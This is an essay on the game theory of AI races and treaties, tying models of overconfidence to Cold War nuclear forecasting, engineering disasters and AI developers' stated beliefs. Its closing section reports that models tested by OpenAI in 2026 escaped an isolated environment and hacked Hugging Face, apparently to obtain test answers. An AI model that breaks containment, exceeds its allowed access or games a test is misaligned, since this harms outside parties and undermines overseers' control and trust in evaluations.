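Suppose two states are bargaining over a prize worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. One state, the proposer, offers the other a share. The receiver would win 70 percent of wars if it is strong and 40 percent if it is weak, so it accepts 0.6 or more if strong and 0.3 or more if weak. Offering 0.6 guarantees peace and leaves the proposer with 0.4. Offering 0.3 leaves the proposer with 0.7 if the receiver is weak, but leads to war if the receiver is strong, which gives the proposer an expected payoff of 0.2. The proposer does better on average by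 offering 0.3 if it thinks there is less than a 60 percent chance that the receiver is strong.

War breaks out in this model only when the opponent is strong and the first state thinks that unlikely enough to gamble on a weak one. Slantchev and Tarar call this mutual optimism, because the first state is confident enough to risk war and the opponent knows that it is strong. Neither side is biased, and both start from the same prior.

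Fey and Ramsay had anticipated this kind of model. They point out that the first state learns that its opponent is strong as soon as the opponent rejects the offer, and it would then prefer to settle. The war happens only because the rules of the game don't allow another offer.

Each side of the dispute describes part of an AI race. Slantchev and Tarar's objection applies because a developer can race without its rival's agreement but cannot impose a treaty on it. But AI developers can also keep talking after a rejected offer, as Fey and Ramsay's argument requires. In another paper, Fey and Ramsay find that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is never necessary for war, and war can start even when both sides are pessimistic about winning.

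The dispute matters much less when rivals have different priors. Smith and Stam (2006) defend a model in which two nations start with different beliefs about who would win a war, and this difference is one of the basic causes of war. Fey and Ramsay accept that such beliefs can lead to war, but in *The Common Priors Assumption* (2005) they reject Smith and Stam's reasons for abandoning the common prior. They also prove that any model with different priors has an equivalent in which the players share a prior but process information badly. They prefer the second kind because it makes the source of the disagreement explicit.

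Now suppose Alice and Bob can't see their dice, but each is simply convinced that they have a 60 percent chance of winning the bet. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, each expects to gain 0.2 before the fee. Fey and Ramsay set the fee below one sixth, so both agree to bet. Bob's willingness doesn't worry Alice, because she attributes it to his poor judgement.

The optimists in the race treaty are in the same position, because they agree to disagree. If a rival rejects a generous treaty, an unbiased developer should wonder whether the rival is further ahead than it seemed, but an optimist will conclude only that the rival is overconfident.

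### Waiting for the other side to learn

Optimists who disagree about who would win may put off an agreement until events settle the question. Yildiz shows in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* that this depends on whether they expect each other's beliefs to change.

In Yildiz's model, two people divide a dollar that loses value every day they fail to agree. Each day, one of them is picked at random to make an offer, which is an advantage. Both overrate their chances of being picked, and each knows that the other does.

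Suppose first that the dollar is worth 100 cents today, 70 cents tomorrow and nothing after that. Each person is sure that they will make tomorrow's offer. Whoever makes it can take all 70 cents, because the other person would get nothing by refusing. Each therefore wants at least 70 cents today, and they can't agree because there are only 100 cents to divide.

Now suppose the bargaining can last four days, with the dollar losing 30 percent of its value each day. The argument works backwards:

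- On the third day they would fail to agree, because each would expect to take the whole dollar on the fourth.
- On the second day they know that failure means waiting two more days, when the dollar will have lost about half its value. Each will settle for 49 percent, so the person making the offer can keep only 51 percent.
- On the first day, each person expects at most 51 percent of 70 cents, or about 36 cents, from waiting. They agree at once.

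Yildiz proves that two optimistic bargainers agree immediately if they will remain optimistic for long enough. Both know that bargaining will be just as difficult tomorrow, so they gain little by waiting.

This is only partly reassuring for arms control, because the theorem concerns optimism about shares in a later agreement. Yildiz warns that people who are optimistic about something they could do without an agreement, such as winning the race, may wait for the chance to do it, no matter how long the other side stays optimistic. In the last row of the treaty table, more days of bargaining would not produce a deal unless someone's beliefs changed.

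The result also changes when optimists expect to learn. In *Waiting to Persuade*, Yildiz lets both bargainers update their beliefs as they see who gets to make offers. Each believes it is right, so it expects events to convince the other soon. Both therefore think waiting is worthwhile, though at most one of them can be right about whose beliefs will change. They reach agreement only on a date that both could have worked out at the beginning.

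The delay ends when the learning slows down, which can happen long before the optimism disappears. Suppose one person initially expects to make half of all offers, the other expects to make three quarters, and each round of delay costs 1 percent of the dollar. If both are fairly open to evidence, their optimism stays large enough that it could block a deal for about 95 rounds, but by Yildiz's bound they settle in fewer than ten. If they held the same beliefs more firmly, they would settle sooner, or immediately if the beliefs were firm enough.

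If AI developers behave like this, lead optimism should delay agreements more than safety optimism does, because developers get better feedback about who is ahead than about the danger. If two labs each expect the next generation of models to prove their superiority, both have a reason to put off negotiating until then. A disagreement about the danger gives them less reason to wait, because neither can expect to win it soon. In Yildiz's model, waiting only shrinks the dollar being divided, but AI labs would keep racing while they waited.

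### Confidence and aggression in war games

Experiments give some support to the idea that optimists are quicker to fight. In 2006 Dominic Johnson and colleagues had 200 volunteers play the leaders of fictional countries in a computer war game and predict how they would rank among all the players. Those who started wars predicted they would rank 60th on average, and those who avoided war predicted 75th. The true average rank is about 100, so the players as a whole were overconfident, and those with the highest expectations tended to perform worst.

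Men were overconfident in this game and women were not. Among players of the same sex, testosterone levels in saliva were unrelated to how well they expected to do.

Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) followed this up in *Dead Certain* because players in a war game may simply be trying to win. They asked 130 men at a Californian university how they would respond, as US president, to a hijacked airliner, a resurgence of the Taliban in Afghanistan and a possible coup in Latin America. For each crisis, the men chose a concession, negotiation or a military attack, and rated its chance of success from 0 to 10.

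The more confident men chose more aggressive policies, as did the more conservative men and those who favoured using force in the real disputes with Iraq and Iran. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they measured confidence, not overconfidence, because nobody can know whether the policies would have worked.

These results fit the theory but don't test it closely. Neither experiment assigned people to be confident, so confidence may not have caused the aggression. A player who already planned to attack might have expected a higher rank for that reason, and the men in the second experiment rated a policy they had chosen. That experiment also had no opponent, so it can't show whether two optimists would fail to find a deal that both preferred. A difference of 15 places out of 200 is also modest. The experiments make a link between optimism and fighting more plausible, but they don't indicate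 how much optimism would prevent an AI treaty.

### Sharing knowledge and allowing inspections

A leader in an AI race might try to pay a laggard to stay out. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, explain why such a deal tends to fail. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer threaten to catch up, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment at the start fails too, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

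Stafford and Trager propose that the laggard give up one dangerous line of research in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. This shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise, which gives the leader a lasting reason to comply. The proposal is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so, though Stafford and Trager note that alliances also helped keep the number low.

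When the stakes are high, the deal works only if the gap between the rivals is moderate, because a leader too far ahead doesn't need a deal and a laggard too close behind would rather race. Lead optimism makes the leader overestimate the gap and the laggard underestimate it. Suppose a deal is possible when the gap is between 6 and 18 months, and the true gap is 12. If the leader thinks it is 20 months ahead and the laggard thinks it is 4 months behind, both may reject a deal that would have suited them.

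The leader might still want the deal if it knows that the laggard plans to race, because even a hopeless attempt to catch up could cause a disaster for everyone. A leader that is also optimistic about safety lacks this reason. Once the deal is signed, though, the laggard's overconfidence could make it more stable. The laggard's threat to resume the race is more believable if it thinks it could win, so the leader has more reason to keep sharing.

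Stafford and Trager find that these deals can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. But the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to expose cheating often reveal so much that they endanger the inspected state.

Optimism makes this problem worse in two ways. First, it raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. In the race treaty, that chance is 64 percent for unbiased rivals and about 80 percent for rivals with either kind of optimism. If the strictest inspections the rivals can tolerate would catch a cheat 70 percent of the time, unbiased rivals would comply and optimistic ones would cheat. Second, a developer that overrates its lead will probably also overrate the value of its secrets, and so tolerate less inspection. Optimists also need good monitoring because a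 rival's hidden systems take time to come to light, a delay that made pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### The 2026 proposals to pace frontier AI

Such agreements became a practical question for AI companies in 2026. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival companies, voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

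Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, explains in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the letter asks for the ability to slow down later and does not ask anybody to slow down yet. This makes it easier for people with very different beliefs about the danger to sign. One signer, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 percent. Another, the policy writer Dean Ball, thinks things will probably go extremely well with "even moderate prudence".

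A safety optimist can accept a conditional promise to slow down because it doesn't expect the condition to arise. Suppose slowing down would cost a developer 10 units of profit. If the developer sees a 5 percent chance of having to slow down, the promise costs it half a unit on average. A developer that sees a 40 percent chance expects to lose 4 units, but it also sees much more benefit in being able to slow its rivals.

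The same disagreement will return when someone has to decide whether the condition has been met. An optimist that signed because it expected no danger will tend to read ambiguous evidence as showing no danger. A conditional agreement between optimists therefore needs a trigger that outsiders can measure. The policy writer Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests an agreement that would provide one. American companies, given limited exemptions from competition law, would fund an independent body to test systems and enforce coordinated delays. Hammond leaves China until after the companies have solved the problem at home.

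Companies' optimism about their own lead could even help them comply with some kinds of pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's version, the firm that is ahead waits for the other to catch up. If both firms believed they were ahead, and the danger made waiting worthwhile, both would wait.

Lead optimism is a more serious obstacle to a full halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, fewer than were used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and require approval for runs above 10²². It would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence and keep any group of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored facilities.

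Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead under the agreement. They estimate that if it paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American government that believed its lead was 18 months would think it was giving up three times as much. They argue for signing partly on the grounds that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, but this will not persuade a government that puts the chance far lower.

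The plan by Scher and colleagues relies more on verifying compliance than on trust. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to chips, and the United States and China could each check the other independently. The race treaty suggests that optimists would need verification this strict, but it works only after they have signed. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will to sign does not yet exist.

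Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz also quotes, argues that the situation has become so dangerous that a lab should stop even without an agreement, and that this would make it easier for others to stop. Irving adds that the conclusion depends on how great the danger is. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but was much less sure than two weeks earlier. Fudenberg and Koh's model also has a level of danger above which a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. A firm that perceives only half the danger will not slow down on its own until the true danger is twice that level.

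## Historical rivals who misjudged their lead or their safety

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to place the technology under international control. Many of the officials behind the offer expected the American monopoly to last much longer than it did. The negotiations that followed are probably the closest historical parallel to an AI treaty between rivals who misjudge which of them is ahead.

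### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that a government committee heard two forecasts in 1945 of how long this would take. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected the Soviets to need three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought 20 years more likely, a figure Conant called "highly unsafe".

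Bush and Conant were right, but their view did not prevail. President Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement, according to the online magazine War on the Rocks. In 1946, by one official's record, Secretary of State James Byrnes told the American negotiator, Bernard Baruch, that Conant had learned nothing about Soviet atomic work on a visit to Moscow. The official also recorded that "the assumption is that they know nothing". Byrnes treated a lack of information about the Soviet programme as evidence that the Soviets had made little progress.

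The CIA made its own forecasts, which Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces through the agency's files.

| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | Probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The last of these came five days before the test. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents about the test, found that a CIA paper still gave the 1953 date on 20 September, three weeks after the test. The first forecast was the best because it was the vaguest, and as the analysts studied the question further, they became more certain of a date that was nearly four years too late. In Moore and Healy's terms, they combined overplacement with overprecision.

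The analysts had evidence that should have changed their minds. From December 1946, an engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending very pure calcium to the Soviet Union. Shipments soon reached 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much pure calcium was making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of it a month.

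The analysts set this evidence aside because prewar geological surveys had found too little Soviet uranium to support such a programme. At 60 tons a month, the Soviets would have used up their estimated supplies in less than four years. In June 1947, the analysts concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly. In fact, the Soviets had been mining usable ore in the Urals since at least 1946.

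This resembles the error of the overconfident lab in Heidhues and colleagues' model, except that the CIA's analysts were certain about Soviet ore instead of their own skill. A year later they partly revised their view of the ore. In their July 1948 memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, they raised the number of bombs the Soviets could make but still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first.

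Optimism does not explain the whole error. Burr estimates that spying on the Manhattan Project saved the Soviets a year or two, and the analysts didn't know how much the spies had learned. An unbiased forecaster with the same information could therefore have predicted the bomb a year or two too late. Inattention also played a part. The CIA's estimates office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb.

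American planners overestimated their own arsenal too. Zaidi and Dafoe report in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that in January 1946 one group of military planners assumed it could use 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. The planners did not know the true number because it was secret.

### What the imagined lead did to arms control

Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. An international authority would take over the most dangerous nuclear activities, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. In the first stage, the Soviet Union would open its uranium resources to a survey, while the United States would keep its bombs until a later stage. Five days later, the Soviet Union countered with a proposal to ban and destroy the bombs first.

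Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, thought the plan was unfair. He said the Soviets' only two cards were American ignorance of their scientific progress and American ignorance of their uranium. Under the plan, they would have to show both cards before the Americans decided whether to continue the game.

When Baruch spoke, the American nuclear monopoly had 38 months left. It would have had 84 months left if the CIA's later estimate of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb had been right. Wu infers from the course of the negotiations that such estimates led American officials to think they could get international control on their own terms and could safely insist on disputed points. Wu's inference fits the bargaining models, in which a leader that overestimates its lead asks for too much.

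But better forecasts would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call its failure overdetermined, since it faced several obstacles that might each have been enough to defeat it. The Soviet Union would have seen inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States as a mortal threat. Many American officials also wanted to keep the bomb because the army had shrunk too much to defend Europe without it. Lead optimism, which may have made the American terms harsher, was another obstacle.

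The imagined lead may have had more influence on how hard the United States competed. Zaidi and Dafoe find that most policymakers were not very worried about an arms race because they were sure they could stay ahead. After the Soviet test, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and in April a government report, NSC 68, called for a huge increase in military spending. Burr says the loss of the monopoly was one reason for the report. In the Tullock contest, too, rivals work hardest when the race looks even. But the Korean War began in June 1950, so the lost lead can't account for all the spending that followed.

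Soviet leaders kept their test secret, Burr explains, to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up. They were in the same position as the well-informed rival in the one-shot race, which loses if it tells a lead optimist the truth.

### German physicists at Farm Hall

In the summer of 1945 the British held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. On 6 August the scientists heard that an American atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. The website German History in Documents and Images has published part of the record as *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*.

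At first the scientists refused to believe the news. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of nuclear fission, had not expected a bomb for another twenty years. Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the group, did not "believe a word of the whole thing". An official radio announcement that evening convinced them. The next day Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker took a newspaper report to mean that the Allies still had no working reactor, and that German reactor research would therefore still be valuable. The Manhattan Project had in fact achieved a chain reaction in December 1942, which the Germans had never managed to do.

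Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, concludes that the Germans sincerely thought their uranium research was well ahead of everyone else's and saw no need to check. They could have found clues, as the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov did in 1942 when he noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission and concluded that they must have a secret programme. Early in 1945, someone in Germany sent a list of questions about heavy water, which German reactor designs relied on, to a supposed agent in the United States whose radio the FBI controlled. By then the Americans were already running large reactors that used carbon instead.

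The Germans' belief was not always wrong. Walker finds in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* that their work kept almost exactly level with the Allies' until the end of 1941. The German army's weapons office then decided not to expand the work to an industrial scale because the war had turned against Germany, other projects needed the same resources, and a bomb was a distant prospect.

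Lead optimism does not seem to have caused that decision, since none of those reasons depends on what the Allies were doing, but it may help explain why nobody reconsidered the decision later. If German officials had known about the Manhattan Project, they might have pushed for a larger effort. But Germany could hardly have afforded a project on that scale, so knowing about the Allied one might not have changed the outcome.

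The transcripts are better evidence of the scientists' surprise than of their motives. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) explains that the British transcribed only what they considered important, and that the scientists soon agreed on a common account of what they had done in the war. Some may also have suspected that someone was listening. Heisenberg told two versions of what seems to be the same story, in which an official asked in 1944 whether the Americans could build an atomic bomb. In the first version he confidently answered no, and in the second he answered that they certainly could.

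### Races against rivals who were not racing

The Allies also feared that the Germans were ahead. Robert Furman, who ran foreign intelligence for the Manhattan Project, said in an interview quoted by the Nuclear Museum that the project "was built on fear" of a German bomb. Many of its scientists were refugees who had studied under German scientists and knew how good they were.

The fear was reasonable at first, because German scientists had discovered fission and kept pace with the Allies for nearly three years. It became mistaken when the German army chose not to expand its project, just as the American one was starting to grow. The Allies had misjudged Germany's decisions more than its capabilities. According to the Nuclear Museum, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the intelligence mission sent to investigate the German project, had concluded by November 1944 that Germany had no bomb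 and was unlikely to get one soon, but the Manhattan Project continued.

The size of the Manhattan Project doesn't show how likely American leaders thought a German bomb was. If a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe, even a 10 percent chance of one could justify the expense. The Allies may therefore have raced as a precaution, with beliefs roughly correct given the information they had.

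The "missile gap" is a clearer example of a mistaken forecast. *Are you really in a race?*, a forum post that draws on the memoirs of the former military analyst Daniel Ellsberg, describes it. The Soviet Union tested a long-range missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite in October. In November a group of experts warned the White House in the Gaither Report that the Soviets were getting ahead. In 1958 the CIA and the US Air Force predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred long-range missiles by 1961. A new estimate in 1961 put the number at only four, when the United States had about 40.

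The United States had meanwhile rushed to build missiles. The post suggests that this brought large missile forces forward by about five years, though that is a guess about what would otherwise have happened. The United States had already made a similar mistake with bombers. In the mid-1950s, American intelligence expected the Soviets to have hundreds of a new long-range bomber, but they built only 93, and the United States expanded its own bomber fleet to more than 2,500.

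The United States was further ahead than it thought in both the German and the Soviet case, which is the opposite of lead optimism. The extra effort that followed fits the Tullock contest, as did the build-up after the Soviet test.

Bias may not have been the main cause of the American belief in a missile gap. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages". Those missiles were imaginary, but the boasts helped to start an arms build-up. Stalin, by contrast, had kept the Soviet atomic bomb secret, which avoided alarming the Americans for a few weeks.

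Intelligence analysts also had reason to prefer overestimating a rival to underestimating it. The CIA closed its estimates office in 1950, and the office's critics cited its failure to predict the Soviet bomb as their main example. The overestimate of the German project had brought no similar punishment. Analysts who remembered this might well have decided that forecasting too many Soviet missiles was safer for them than forecasting too few.

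### Challenger, Castle Bravo and the 737 MAX

An organisation can go ahead with something dangerous because it misjudges the risk, because somebody hides the risk from the decision-makers, or because the decision-makers know the risk and accept it to keep to a schedule. Only the first is safety optimism. Real disasters usually involve a mixture, and the proportions matter because better information about the risk would not help decision-makers who already know it.

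The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates at NASA of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 flight in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher risks and managers the lower ones. For the main engines alone, NASA's management put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, engineers at the NASA centre responsible for them said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100.

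The engineers were much closer to the truth. By the time the shuttle fleet retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. But experience before 1986 could not have settled the argument, because even with a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the shuttle had a 79 percent chance of safely completing the 24 flights before the accident.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They might have been reassuring the government to keep its funding, or they might have believed the figure because they were out of touch with their own engineers. Their behaviour suggests that they did not fully believe it. NASA and its contractor were already working on the weak joints in the booster rockets in 1985, and people who expected to lose one shuttle in 100,000 flights would have had little reason to prioritise that work. If the managers did doubt their figure, the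 gap between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 overstates their optimism about safety.

The launch decision also involved pressure and poor communication. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985 and was trying to work up to 24 a year. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in temperatures below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), and the morning would be far colder. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The commission found that the senior officials who gave the final approval had not heard about the engineers' objection.

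The Castle Bravo test is a purer case of error. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, as part of the programme it had accelerated after the Soviet test. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that the lithium-7 in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, but it produced extra fuel for the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September.

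Nobody knew Castle Bravo's true yield before the test, so nobody could have hidden it. There is also little sign that the designers underestimated the danger to get their way, since they wanted a powerful bomb. Another bomb in the same series, Castle Koon, yielded about a tenth of what they expected. Errors in both directions look more like overprecision than optimism. The designers trusted their calculations too much, and the people who set the safety zone relied on the predicted yield.

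The test's commanders also made the consequences worse by going ahead after the wind forecast had become less favourable during the night. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, later said that the fishing boat must have been inside the danger area, when it had been outside. He made this false claim after the accident, so it can't have been a cause.

Boeing's 737 MAX is the case that looks most like a commercial race. Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling airliner, in December 2010. In July 2011 American Airlines, a long-standing Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing launched the 737 MAX the following month, updating an old design because a new aircraft would have taken years longer. The update included software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered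 it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

Investigators for the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives, who reported in 2020, found error, concealment and pressure together:

- Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a false activation of MCAS within about four seconds.
- One of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not pass this on to the regulator.
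- Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. This gave the company a strong reason to play down anything new in how the aircraft flew.

In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS. Only one of them stood trial, and the jury acquitted him. Prosecutors had thousands of internal messages to read but could not persuade the jury of what he had known and intended.

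The 737 MAX case fits models of a laggard better than any model of optimism. Boeing knew it was behind and cut corners to catch up, as the trailing state sometimes does in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Boeing did misjudge the danger when it assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, but it already had a test result that contradicted this assumption. It also bore much of the cost of the disaster, while Airbus benefited. A developer in an AI race model has less reason to be careful than Boeing had, because its rivals share the harm.

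### What cases chosen by their outcome can prove

Historical examples can easily repeat a mistake made on the night before the Challenger launch. The engineers and managers compared the temperatures of only those earlier flights on which the rubber seals in the boosters had been damaged. Some of those flights had been cold and some warm, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The commission later included the flights without damage and found that seals had been damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above, but on all four of the colder flights.

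A historian who looks for overconfidence only in disasters may wrongly conclude that it caused them. Suppose that managers in 160 of 200 large projects write an overconfident memo, and that confidence has no effect on the result. If ten projects fail, about eight of them will have such a memo in their files. But so will about 152 of the 190 successful projects, which the historian didn't examine.

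Confident rivals who were right are easy to overlook. The German army's weapons office correctly decided that an atomic bomb would come too late to help Germany. In October 1961 the American government correctly announced that it was ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the rivals in the battleship race of the early 1900s may also have judged each other correctly. The committee that heard Groves's forecast of 20 years for a Soviet atomic bomb, a popular example of American complacency, also heard the correct forecast from Bush and Conant.

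People wrote most of the documents for a purpose, which also makes them harder to trust. After the Soviet test, the CIA's director told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months". That was true only of the earliest date it had considered possible, not the date it had called most likely. Heisenberg's draft of a 1946 article stated plainly that a reactor could produce material for explosives, but Walker shows that the published version was much vaguer. Later accounts can also be wrong. In a CIA journal in 2005, Steury described Heisenberg as on the verge of building a bomb in 1945, which Walker's research contradicts.

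The Soviet bomb and the missile gap show that experts with large budgets and everything at stake can make large errors about a rival or a danger. They don't show how common such errors are, or whether the outcome would have been different without them.

Zaidi and Dafoe recommend drawing lessons from how people handled information in a single historical episode rather than from how it ended. By that standard, the CIA's handling of the Bitterfeld calcium evidence is more informative than the date of the Soviet test. Its analysts gave too little weight to good evidence, which would have been a mistake even if the Soviet bomb had taken until 1953.

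A fairer test would use every forecast an organisation made on a subject, including the accurate ones. The American forecasts described here are only a small part of such a record, but they already count against the idea that rivals always overrate their lead. American officials overestimated their lead over the Soviet Union in the 1940s and underestimated it in the 1950s. Diagnostic expectations allow errors in both directions, but in the basic model each error should fade once the news stops. Belief in the missile gap lasted about four years, so either analysts must have kept receiving alarming news or something other than overreaction must have sustained the error.

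## What is known about the beliefs of AI developers

American forecasts during the Cold War erred in both directions, so history is a poor guide to which way AI developers will err. The direct evidence about developers is better for their beliefs about who is ahead, because outsiders can roughly measure this and compare the result with what company heads and officials said at the time. The evidence for their beliefs about the chance of a disaster comes mostly from smaller surprises, such as a failed safety test, since nobody can measure the chance of a disaster that hasn't happened.

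### Who is ahead

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had chaired a US government commission on AI, said the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China in AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier.

Estimates after that were in months. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave one within days in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, gave another that June. DeepSeek published an estimate of its own when it released its V4 model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The table compares these statements with two measurements of how far the best downloadable models, which are Chinese, trail the best closed ones.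 The research group Epoch AI made the first in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Sebastian Raschka made the second in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Date | Source | China's distance behind |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Schmidt | 2 to 3 years |
| January 2025 | Amodei | 7 to 10 months |
| June 2025 | Sacks | 3 to 6 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | 3 to 6 months |
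| October 2026 | Epoch AI, measured on hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka, measured on general benchmarks | 3 months |

Schmidt's figure looks like lead optimism, but the later ones don't, since they are close to the measured gaps, though the dates and models differ. Sacks and DeepSeek, who are on opposite sides of the race, also gave the same range. Rivals who agree about who is ahead, and by how much, are not mutually optimistic about their current positions, though each may still expect to win.

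Investors reacted to DeepSeek's R1 more sharply than developers did. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost about 17 percent of its market value on 27 January 2025 and reached a new high within six months. The recovery suggests that investors overreacted, though other news in those months may also explain it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would keep a lead, but a smaller one than in previous years.

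All of these figures compare released models, and labs keep better ones in-house. OpenAI (2026) mentions a research prototype, never intended for release, that was more capable than its best public model at the time. Hidden models can cause lead optimism even in labs that aren't vain. Suppose two equally advanced labs each keep their newest system secret for four months. If each compares its secret system with the other's public one, both will think they are four months ahead. A lab can correct for this by assuming that its rival is hiding just as much.

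The published estimates compare the United States with China. In some of the models, the gap between leading labs matters most, but the leading American labs rarely give a figure for their lead over each other.

### Stated odds of disaster

In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25 percent. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, gave roughly 40 percent for an outcome about as bad as extinction. Mowshowitz records that Thomas called that estimate "very approximate vibes" that change from day to day. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the median answer for extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was 5 percent.

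At least some people at a leading lab see more danger than the typical researcher does. They could still be safety optimists, since the safety optimists in the one-shot race also thought disaster was likely.

People who give low odds of an existential catastrophe from AI seem to differ from others more in what they expect to happen than in which outcomes they would object to. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made about AI on a popular podcast. It compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found that the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and causal claims. For example, the researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today,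 but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

This is mild evidence that the race models are right to assume developers differ in m, the share of the risk they perceive, and not in their appetite for risk. It's only mild because Koçak and colleagues studied what people say in public, which need not be what persuaded them. A podcast guest who was willing to gamble with other people's lives would be unlikely to admit it, since saying that the risk is small sounds much better.

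### When tests and incidents contradicted a developer

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. OpenAI says it ran the test in a "highly isolated environment" and left off the safeguards it uses in its products so it could see the models' full ability. The models got out onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

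Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already given good reason to expect that the models were capable of such a hack. OpenAI predicted the danger of the models better than the strength of its own containment, which it overrated. This is an example of safety optimism about a particular safeguard.

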